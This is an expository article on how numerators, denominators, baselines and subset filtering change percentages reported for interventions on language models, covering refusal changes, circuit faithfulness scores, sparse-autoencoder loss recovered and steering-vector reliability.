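# How denominator and conditioning choices shape claims about interventions on AI models

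## Numerators, denominators and baselines in tests of interventions

An intervention on an AI model is a deliberate change to its weights, internal activations or input, made to see how its behaviour changes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed when people use it. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for each piece of text. Some researchers intervene to learn which internal part produces a behaviour. Others want to know how easily someone could break a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

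Ablation switches off an internal part of the model, usually by replacing its output with zero or an average value. Steering adds a fixed vector, a list of numbers that stands for some concept or tendency, to the activations while the model writes. Unlearning trains the model further to remove particular knowledge, and fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples to teach it a behaviour. Jailbreaking typically leaves the weights alone and rewrites the request, for instance by adding a phrase or encoding the text, so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse.

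Researchers usually report the effect of an intervention as a percentage. The percentage depends on a numerator (the cases that changed), a denominator (the set of cases, or the reference quantity, that the numerator is divided by) and a baseline (the condition the altered model is compared with). Changing any of the three can change the percentage, even if the responses stay the same.

### One result, four percentages

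A hypothetical model refuses 200 of 1,000 prompts before an intervention and 50 of the same prompts after it. The model now answers 160 of the prompts it had refused and refuses 10 that it had answered (200 − 160 + 10 = 50). These counts yield at least four accurate figures.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points fewer refusals | 20% − 5% | How much does the refusal rate fall over all 1,000 prompts? |
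| 75% reduction | 15 ÷ 20 | What part of the original refusal rate has gone, after new refusals are set against lost ones? |
| 80% of refusals removed | 160 ÷ 200 | Of the prompts the model refused before, how many does it now answer? |
| 1.25% new refusals | 10 ÷ 800 | Of the prompts the model answered before, how many does it now refuse? |

The top two rows reflect a distinction that medical statisticians have long made. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) call the subtraction a difference (or absolute) measure and the division a ratio (or relative) measure. A relative measure does not show the starting level. If the model had refused 4 prompts in 1,000 and then 1, the reduction would also be 75%, but the drop would be 0.3 percentage points. For that reason, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a medical guideline,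 recommends giving both figures. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials do so.

Relative figures also depend on which outcome one counts. Refusals fell by 75%, while answers rose from 800 to 950, an increase of just under 19%. The change is 15 percentage points in both cases, but with opposite signs. Training slides from the medical review network Cochrane (2022) make the same point about risk ratios and advise researchers to choose the event carefully and in advance.

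A normalised score divides the effect by a reference gap instead of by the starting rate. Suppose a researcher has a second version of the model, trained never to refuse, and uses the 20-point gap between the two versions' refusal rates as the reference. The intervention's 15-point effect then scores 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the second version still refuses 4% of prompts, the gap shrinks to 16 points and the same 15-point effect scores 94%.

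The baseline matters as much. All the figures so far compare the altered model with the untouched one, but almost any disturbance may reduce refusals slightly. If a random vector of the same size brings refusals down from 200 to 180, the drop specific to this intervention is 13 points, not 15. Placebos pose the same problem in drug trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites an analysis of osteoarthritis trials in which different placebos (swallowed, injected, rubbed on) had different effects, enough to shift the apparent benefit of the drugs. Among AI studies, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) runs identical items through the intervention, a sham, and a random-direction change matched to the intervention in impact, so readers can subtract the effect of disturbance alone.

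### The paired outcome table

The clearest way to distinguish the four percentages is to report the counts used to calculate them. A paired outcome table classifies each prompt by its outcome without the intervention and its outcome with it.

| | Refused after | Answered after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Answered before** | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

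Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, prove a small identity about such tables. Their benchmark holds 1,145 requests with an impossible premise buried in them, and they wanted to know whether a warning added to the prompt only rescues failures or also spoils successes. Write $Y_i(0)=1$ if prompt $i$ counts as a success without the intervention, and $Y_i(1)=1$ if it counts as a success with it; otherwise the value is 0. Let $R$ be the share of prompts rescued (0 becomes 1) and $Q$ the share made worse (1 becomes 0). Then

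$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big)=R-Q.$$

For each prompt, the difference in brackets is +1 if the intervention rescued it, −1 if the intervention made it worse, and 0 if nothing changed. Adding these up and dividing by $N$ gives the rescued share minus the worsened share, so the net gain is at most $R$, and equals $R$ only when no prompt got worse.

In the running example, if an answer counts as a success, $R$ is 16% and $Q$ is 1%, which gives the 15 points. (Someone who wants the model to refuse would swap the labels and get −15.) $R$ and $Q$ also follow from the two conditional figures: 80% of the one-fifth of prompts that the model used to refuse is 16% of all prompts, and 1.25% of the four-fifths that it used to answer is 1%.

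Refusal rates before and after an intervention don't determine how many prompts changed from refused to answered, or from answered to refused. Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 prompts (20%) before the intervention and 50 (5%) after it. If the model also refused all 50 of those prompts before, the intervention removed 150 refusals and created none. If it answered all 50 before, the intervention removed all 200 original refusals and created 50 new ones. The 15-point drop is therefore consistent with removing anywhere from 75% to 100% of the original refusals, and with creating new refusals on anywhere from none to 6.25% of the 800 prompts the model originally answered.

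Real tables can be much messier than the invented one. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one model rewrite the prompts given to another and compared the results on each test question before and after. On 49 questions about the law of hearsay, GPT-4o-mini gained 8 correct answers and lost 9, so accuracy fell by only one question although 17 outcomes changed. On a privacy task with GPT-4.1 Mini, 10 outcomes changed and all were gains. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of changes in both directions churn, which is 170 prompts, or 17%, in the running example. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how models describe cultural objects, reports this flip rate alongside the net change. It also reports a loss rate, whose denominator is earlier successes, and a gain rate, whose denominator is earlier failures.

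Some churn is noise, because many models pick their words partly at random. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, two runs under identical conditions disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, a formula used in *After the Fix* (2026). That is 50% for a prompt at even odds and still 18% for one that succeeds nine times in ten. Noise could also explain most of the 10 new refusals. If the untouched model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of refusing each of the 800 prompts it answered, a plain rerun would produce about 8 new refusals. *After the Fix* also applies McNemar's test, which sets the unchanged cases aside and checks whether the changed ones split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The split between 160 lost refusals and 10 new ones is far more uneven than that, but a split of 8 against 9 is not.

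Repeating each question separates real changes from noise more directly. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a significance test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems rose 7.3 points, but while the newer model did reliably better on 17% of the problems, it did reliably worse on 6%. The procedure found essentially no changes when they shuffled the model labels at random, so the 6% is not an artefact of sampling. A researcher who collects ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts still has a sample of 1,000 prompts, and treating the responses as 10,000 separate cases is what Higgins and colleagues call a unit-of-analysis error. The same error occurs when a trial randomises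 people but counts each eye as a separate case.

### The estimand

The right percentage of the four depends on the exact quantity the study sets out to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number.

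*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, builds an estimand from several parts that carry over easily to AI models. The population becomes the set of prompts, and the treatment conditions become the intervention and its baseline. The variable is what researchers record for each prompt, such as whether the model refused or answered, and the summary is how they combine those records, such as a difference in points. The remaining part covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug or die, and a model under strong steering may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

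The estimand for the 15-point figure might be the change in the share of these 1,000 prompts that the model refuses when the part is ablated, compared with when it is untouched, counting gibberish as not refusing. The 80% figure has a different estimand because its population is the 200 prompts refused at the start, so neither figure corrects the other.

When researchers leave this unstated, readers have to reconstruct it, and often they cannot. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, cite a review of medical trials published in 2020 in which readers could not tell from the reported methods of 54% of the trials exactly what the researchers were estimating. A verbal description does not always settle it either. Wu and colleagues report that the language model GLM-5.1 noticed the impossible premise but complied anyway on 44.0% of all items.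 They also give a figure of 86.2%, which they describe as the rate of compliance given that the model is aware of the trap. But its denominator contains only the responses in which the model noticed the trap and complied, or noticed it late, after starting on the sums. It omits the 27.1% of items on which the model noticed the trap and declined, which are surely cases of awareness too. Including those items, the published rates imply a figure of about 56%.

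Estimates from different studies are comparable only if their estimands are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that a jailbreak produced compliance. Their analogy is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that no sample size would fix.

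### Subsets fixed beforehand and subsets formed afterwards

The 80% figure is conditioned on the 200 prompts that the model refused before the intervention. This conditioning is legitimate because the intervention cannot affect what the unmodified model did, and the same prompts are used on both sides of the comparison. The FDA guideline likewise allows a population defined by a characteristic measured at baseline.

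However, such a subset excludes the 10 new refusals, and a high rate within it may mean only a small change overall. Wu and colleagues took the cases in which a model had noticed the impossible premise but complied, and asked again, pointing out the premise. More than 90% of these cases became proper refusals for each of the four models they tried. For Claude Opus 4.6, these cases made up 13.2% of the benchmark, so the gain across the whole benchmark was 12 or 13 percentage points. Chance also affects the rate, since some prompts that a model refused once by luck will get an answer on a rerun with no intervention.

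Subsets formed afterwards are more likely to mislead, and the standard example comes from medicine. The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and compared several drugs with a placebo. Five-year mortality was nearly the same among men assigned to the drug clofibrate (20.0%) and men assigned to placebo (20.9%). But about a third of the men in each of those groups took less than 80% of their medication, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, so it was natural to ask whether the drug had worked for those who did take it.

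The placebo group shows why a trial's analysis cannot simply drop participants who did not take their pills as instructed. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that men who took their placebo faithfully had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who did not. Inert pills are unlikely to explain that gap; the two groups of men differed in other ways. After adjustment for health and habits, both at entry and during the trial, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Adjustment can therefore sometimes deal with the problem, but here it took dozens of measured characteristics. Comparing everyone as assigned needs no such adjustment, because randomisation made the groups alike before anyone took a pill.

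For a model, the counterpart of "everyone assigned" is every prompt on which researchers ran the intervention. The counterpart of "those who took it" is any subset selected by how the altered model responded, such as the prompts it answered or those whose responses passed a coherence filter, a rule that drops unreadable text. Suppose that of the 160 lost refusals in the running example, 100 became gibberish and only 60 became readable answers. The intervention still removed 80% of refusals, but it produced a readable answer for only 30% of the originally refused prompts (60 of 200). A researcher who discards the gibberish first is left with 100 prompts, 60 answered and 40 refused, and reports 60%. That figure leaves out half of the original 200 prompts, and which ones it leaves out depends on how the intervention changed the model's responses.

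AI researchers can test a model on the same prompt with and without an intervention, whereas doctors cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point. A filter that keeps only prompts with readable responses in both conditions therefore compares the same set of prompts, but the result does not cover prompts where the intervention makes the response unreadable. Researchers can instead keep every prompt and count unusable responses as failures, as Xu and Wu do with refusals, cut-off responses and answers in the wrong format.

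A subset is fixed beforehand if it is selected before the intervention under test, even if that selection happens late in the experiment. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly in two wordings, pressures the model until it adopts a false answer on some of them, and only then tests different interventions, so all the interventions are tested on the same questions. As the paper notes, the result holds only for questions on which the model had already given way. An intervention applied earlier could change how many questions the model gives way on, and a comparison restricted to those questions would miss that effect.

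## How much of a model's behaviour a circuit or sparse autoencoder recovers

To test whether a small part of a language model does a certain job, researchers can switch off everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is a normalised score, with the untouched model's behaviour as the reference.

These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between word positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that researchers think performs a particular task. They call a circuit faithful if it behaves like the full model on that task.

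### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that has appeared only once, in this case Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues published this hand-built circuit in 2023 and tested it by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small variations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

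A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gap between two logits fixes the odds between the two words. A gap of 4 puts Mary ahead of John by about 55 to 1, and a gap of 3 by about 20 to 1. The measure that Wang and colleagues used, logit difference recovered, divides the gap in the ablated model $F$, where only the circuit still works normally, by the gap in the full model $M$:

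$$\text{logit difference recovered}=100\%\times\frac{F_{\text{right}}-F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}}-M_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where the subscripts mark the logits of the right and the wrong name.

When the full model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, a score above 100% means that the circuit has a larger logit gap than the full model, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. Measuring logits rather than probabilities also affects the result. If the gap is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit scores 75%. But if probabilities are computed over only the two names, the probability of Mary falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the circuit still gives the right answer and keeps 97% of the probability.

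The original test by Wang and colleagues gave 87%. Miller and colleagues found that the score fell when they took replacement values from a single three-name sentence (resample ablation) instead of an average over many (mean ablation), although for one version of the test the drop could have been chance. It also fell when they ablated at every word position, ignoring those the circuit specifies. The score was higher for sentences that open with the repeated name, and it rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template.

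Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections (edges) but tested it by switching whole heads (nodes) on or off. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections themselves, the scores were substantially higher, and the median was well above 100% when they also used the specified word positions. They found this worrying because testing connections at specified positions matches the original hypothesis best.

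In other circuits the same choice moves the score the opposite way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which the model must copy a word from an earlier, repeated sequence. For each of five models in the open Pythia family, they extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words, then identified the connections that all of that model's circuits shared. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the models when they kept only those connections, and from 51% to 99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The contrast with GPT-2 may come partly from the outcome measured, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% but a logit gap can overshoot the full model's. Either way, no standard correction would convert a node score into an edge score.

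### Averaging before or after dividing

With many prompts, a researcher can either average the gaps and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average the results.

| | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Ratio of means | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Mean of ratios | | | 287.5% |

The two methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Write $F_i$ and $M_i$ for the circuit's and the full model's gap on prompt $i$. Then

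$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{F_i}{M_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}.$$

The ratio of means is therefore also an average of the individual ratios, but it weights each prompt by the full model's gap, so prompt 1 gets 97.6% of the weight. The mean of ratios weights the two prompts equally, although the full model had almost no preference to recover on prompt 2. The probability of the right name on that prompt was 52% for the full model and 62% for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's turns this modest change into a ratio of 500%.

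Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues used the mean of ratios on the same circuit, the percentages were substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A prompt can score this high when the full model's gap is close to zero. For example, a full-model gap of 0.001 and a circuit gap of 0.3 give 30,000%. If the full model rates the wrong name slightly higher than the right one, the sign also flips. A full-model gap of −0.1 and a circuit gap of 0.5 give −500%, even though the circuit did better than the model.

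The ratio of means avoids these extreme values, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the full model has a gap of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has gaps of 1 and 7, the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither prompt. This is a concern for the GPT-2 circuit, where scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

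Newer work tends to use the ratio of means and adds a floor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(C,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]},$$

where $m$ is the logit gap, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. If the full model's average gap is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the fully ablated model's is 1, the circuit scores 67% instead of 75%, because it gets no credit for a preference that survives without it. They also compute the same fraction for the model without the circuit, which they call completeness. It should be close to zero, and if it isn't, other parts of the model can do the job too.

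### Replacement values and the task

Miller and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores can shift with the choice of replacement value without being arbitrary, because that value partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over three-name sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Setting activations to zero removes this shared information, so the circuit must also work out that the next word is a name. Zeros therefore suit an explanation of the whole behaviour, while the average suits an explanation of only the choice between names.

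The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, even in a tiny transformer whose workings are known because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. One such transformer computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out of the circuit, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection must stay in. An earlier comparison of three automatic circuit-finding methods searched with resampled values but scored the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when scored against the circuit for resampled values.

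The replacement value also sets the floor, which is the accuracy left after ablating the whole model. In a task where a model recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, ablating with average activations leaves about 33% accuracy, the rate for random guessing. Ablating with activations from another athlete's prompt leaves 0%, because the other athlete always plays a different sport and the model names that one. If the full model scores 90% and a circuit scores 60%, the circuit recovers 47% of the model's performance above the floor when the floor is 33%, and 67% when the floor is 0%.

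The reply is convincing for replacement values, where each option corresponds to a different question about the model, but not for everything that changed the GPT-2 score. The number of sentences in an average and whether to divide before averaging aren't part of anyone's definition of the task. Miller and colleagues also give a right answer for whether to ablate nodes or edges. By their account, if a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all the same choices, so the studies' scores were not comparable.

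### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

A circuit uses the model's own components. A sparse autoencoder instead translates the activations at one point in the model into a new vocabulary. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called latents or features. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI,

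$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first step scores every latent against the activation and sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero. The second adds up the directions of the remaining latents, weighted by their scores, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Researchers hope that individual latents will stand for recognisable concepts.

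To check whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and measure its loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next. Lower is better. Loss recovered then compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

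Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 originally, 2.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The autoencoder scores 9.8 ÷ 10.0, or 98%. With a milder reference that raises the loss only to 7.0, it scores 4.8 ÷ 5.0, or 96%. With one that raises the loss only to 3.0, it scores 80%. In each case the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, which means that the model's probability for the correct next word falls by about 18% on (geometric) average.

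A large denominator also hides differences between autoencoders. One that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 adds twice as much loss as one that raises it to 2.2, but measured against zeroed activations they score 96% and 98%. Zeroing is especially damaging at the point in the model that Gao and colleagues study, because the activations there carry nearly everything the model has computed so far. They note that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score.

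Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2% on this measure when inserted into GPT-4. They put that figure in a footnote and prefer another: the loss with the autoencoder in place is what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures describe the same reconstruction but differ so much because loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows, so the last small improvement takes most of the compute. The 10% figure uses a reference that people care about and shows that the missing 1.8% represents a lot of compute, though it does not mean that the autoencoder captures a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. But calculating it requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few people outside large laboratories have.

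Similar choices arise when researchers describe what a single latent represents. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic scoring method gives the explanation "active on the word stop" a high score because it covers nearly all the places where the latent is active. This is high recall, since the denominator is the places where the latent is active. The explanation has low precision, where the denominator is the places where it predicts activity, because most uses of "stop" don't activate the latent.

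Evaluating circuits built from autoencoder features involves both kinds of score, plus a choice about how to treat reconstruction error. This error is the part of the activation that the latents fail to capture, and there is always some. Arora and colleagues follow a common convention that includes the error term in the circuit if it matters enough. The circuit's faithfulness score may then include the effect of something the autoencoder did not explain. Circuits made of the model's own neurons have no error term, and when Arora and colleagues compared them with feature circuits, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement. None of these scores predicts the effect of steering with a single feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics of when a feature is active do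 not in general determine that effect either.

### Testing only on prompts the model gets right

Interpretability researchers often drop every prompt that the untouched model answers wrongly. This is sensible because a model that fails at a task may contain no mechanism for it. The filter also removes the negative denominators described above, though not the tiny positive ones. The subset is fixed beforehand, but the score covers only prompts the model answers correctly, so two models that succeed on different prompts are scored on different prompts.

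Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured part of the filter's effect in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They looked for a small set of directions in a model's activations that encodes the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Their test copies that part of the activations from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt. If the donor's correct option is the fourth, the model should answer the recipient prompt with the label of that prompt's fourth option. The filter kept 383 of 440 training prompts for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 360 of 440 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Training on all 440 prompts instead lowered the test score from 90.24% to 89.34% for Gemma and from 99.57% to 97.78% for Qwen.

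These drops are small, and the one for Qwen is within the variation between three training runs. However, Muratore and Mathis removed the filter only from training. The benchmark's official score still uses pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the method works on prompts the model gets wrong.

A second experiment addresses that with school science questions. Gemma answered about 80% of the training questions correctly, and this time nothing was filtered out of training. One version of the method learned from the model's probabilities for the four options, and another learned from the correct answers. Muratore and Mathis then counted how often the recipient's answer became the one the model had preferred on the donor question. The figures for donor questions that the model answered correctly can also be calculated from the published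 rates.

| Version trained on | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs with a wrong donor answer | 478 pairs with a right donor answer (implied) | Benchmark's filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 94.8% | 85.9% | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Correct answers | 92.4% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 71.5% |

The two versions are practically equal on the pairs the model got right, and almost all of the difference between them comes from the 111 pairs that a correctness filter would delete. The order reverses on the benchmark's filtered score, but this is weaker evidence because the 1.4-point lead is about as large as the variation between runs, and the benchmark uses other prompts and rewards only the correct answer. The filter removes the most informative cases for a researcher who wants to know how a model reaches its answers, including its wrong ones.

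### Random circuits, repeat runs and untrained networks

A recovery score of 80% is impressive only if a trivial baseline would score much less. Muratore and Mathis include two such baselines, making no change and copying a randomly chosen set of directions. For one variable in a benchmark version of the indirect object task, the position of the repeated name, no change scores 33.3%, random directions 40.5% and their method 80.1%. For another, the identity of the repeated name, their method scores 99.7%, which would look like the better result without the baselines. But random directions score 99.4% and no change scores 100%, because altering that variable isn't supposed to alter the answer.

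For circuits, the usual control is an equal number of randomly chosen connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits and compared each with 100 random selections, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a fairly weak test, because a circuit in the largest model contains under 3% of the connections, and a random selection that small may not contain any complete path from input to output. Their other control is more demanding because it begins with a partly working circuit. They started with the connections shared by all conditions and added those found for only one group of words, such as rare words. This raised accuracy on that group by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding an equal number of random connections raised it by 1 to 3 points.

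The added connections matter, but they helped almost as much on other words as on the group for which they were found. In the 410-million-parameter model, the gain was 45.0 points on that group and 43.4 on the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and get 96%, where 100% would mean no specialisation. When they used zeros as replacement values, the gains shrank to 0.1 and 0.2 points. The same division would give 200%, which they rightly don't report. They also warn against pooling models. Across all five models, the share of connections common to every condition has a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size, but the average correlation within single models is 0.01.

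Repeat runs show whether a method finds the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew the prompts at random from the original set 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Average overlap was 0.56 with redrawn prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 across redrawn prompts for calling a circuit stable.

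Changing the extraction settings had a larger effect. For a task about comparing years, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a small Llama model. The circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. That figure is low partly because of the denominator, since even a 10-connection circuit entirely inside a 28-connection one would score only 0.36. But 3 shared connections out of a possible 10 is still very few. Even so, the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

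Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that, in their largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions for the same group of words. Even so, a circuit from one extraction did just as well on the test prompts from another. A high faithfulness score is therefore good evidence that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the chosen test, but poor evidence that it is the only such circuit or the one the model mainly relies on.

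Applying an interpretability method to an untrained network provides a baseline for the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions because they had not corrected for running thousands of tests. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and related methods produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. It adds a small demonstration with a randomised version of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

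Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the model too and report both results. Twenty copies are enough for a basic significance test, because if the trained model shows a larger effect than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Randomising only one block of the network, or shuffling the labels instead, takes less compute.

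Recovery percentages are awkward to use in a comparison involving an untrained model. Such a model gives John and Mary almost equal logits, and zeroing its activations should hardly worsen predictions that are already close to guesses. The denominators of logit difference recovered and loss recovered would then both be near zero, so the comparison needs the raw logit differences and losses.

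## Average effects of steering vectors and the prompts that move the wrong way

Studies of steering vectors often report raw logit differences, which avoids the unstable denominators of recovery scores. But they usually average those differences over many prompts, and the average can rise even when the difference falls on a large minority of them.

### Building a vector and measuring its effect

A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two possible answers, of which only one shows the target behaviour. To capture a preference for quick rewards, for instance, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model reads each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and researchers record its activations at the answer in one layer. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the two activations for question $i$, the steering vector is

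$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^+-a_i^-\big).$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, such as the topic, and the average evens out the peculiarities of single questions. Researchers then add $\lambda s$ to the same layer while the model answers new questions. The number $\lambda$ is the steering strength, and a negative strength should suppress the behaviour. (Concept injection, the subject of the next section, uses the same operation.)

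For prompt $i$, let $m_i(\lambda)$ be the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering is $\Delta_i=m_i(\lambda)-m_i(0)$. A prompt is anti-steerable if $\Delta_i$ is negative, meaning that steering made the answer that shows the behaviour less likely relative to the other.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the average effect of steering and the share of samples that moved the wrong way for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They built each vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others, and tried seven formats for the training prompts. Every format raised the average logit difference across the 36 behaviours, but 29% to 43% of test samples, depending on the format, moved against the intended direction. For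 individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Among the six least steerable behaviours, even the average logit difference fell with some formats.

Suppose a steering vector changes the log-odds of the target answer by +3 on 60% of prompts and by −1 on the other 40%. Its mean effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = +1.4, the same as for a vector that adds 1.4 on every prompt. The second vector makes the odds of the target answer about four times higher on every prompt, while the first makes them about 20 times higher on 60% of prompts and cuts them by nearly two-thirds on the rest. If the effects grow in proportion to the vector's strength, doubling the strength doubles the mean to +2.8 and also doubles the drop in log-odds on the 40%, but a plot of the mean against strength shows only a steady rise.

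An earlier informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, described this pattern on a dataset about gun rights, where the average effect rose smoothly with steering strength while a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. It also described an autoencoder latent that seemed important for the indirect object task as a whole but was involved only in sentences that open with the repeated name. The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, and warns that removing examples until the variance shrinks would come close to selecting data to get a desired result.

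The anti-steerable share ignores the size of a shift, so −0.01 counts the same as −5. A negative shift also may not change the answer, since a model whose logit difference falls from 6 to 5 still picks the target. A vector unrelated to the behaviour might push about half of all prompts in each direction, so the natural baseline is nearer 50% than zero. Against that baseline, 43% is a poor result and 3% is a very good one.

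### The steerability slope

Some studies try several strengths and fit a line. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, uses seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The steerability slope is the least-squares slope of the average logit difference $\bar m(\lambda)$ against strength. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it reduces to

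$$S=\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,\bar m(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_k \lambda_k\,\bar m(\lambda_k).$$

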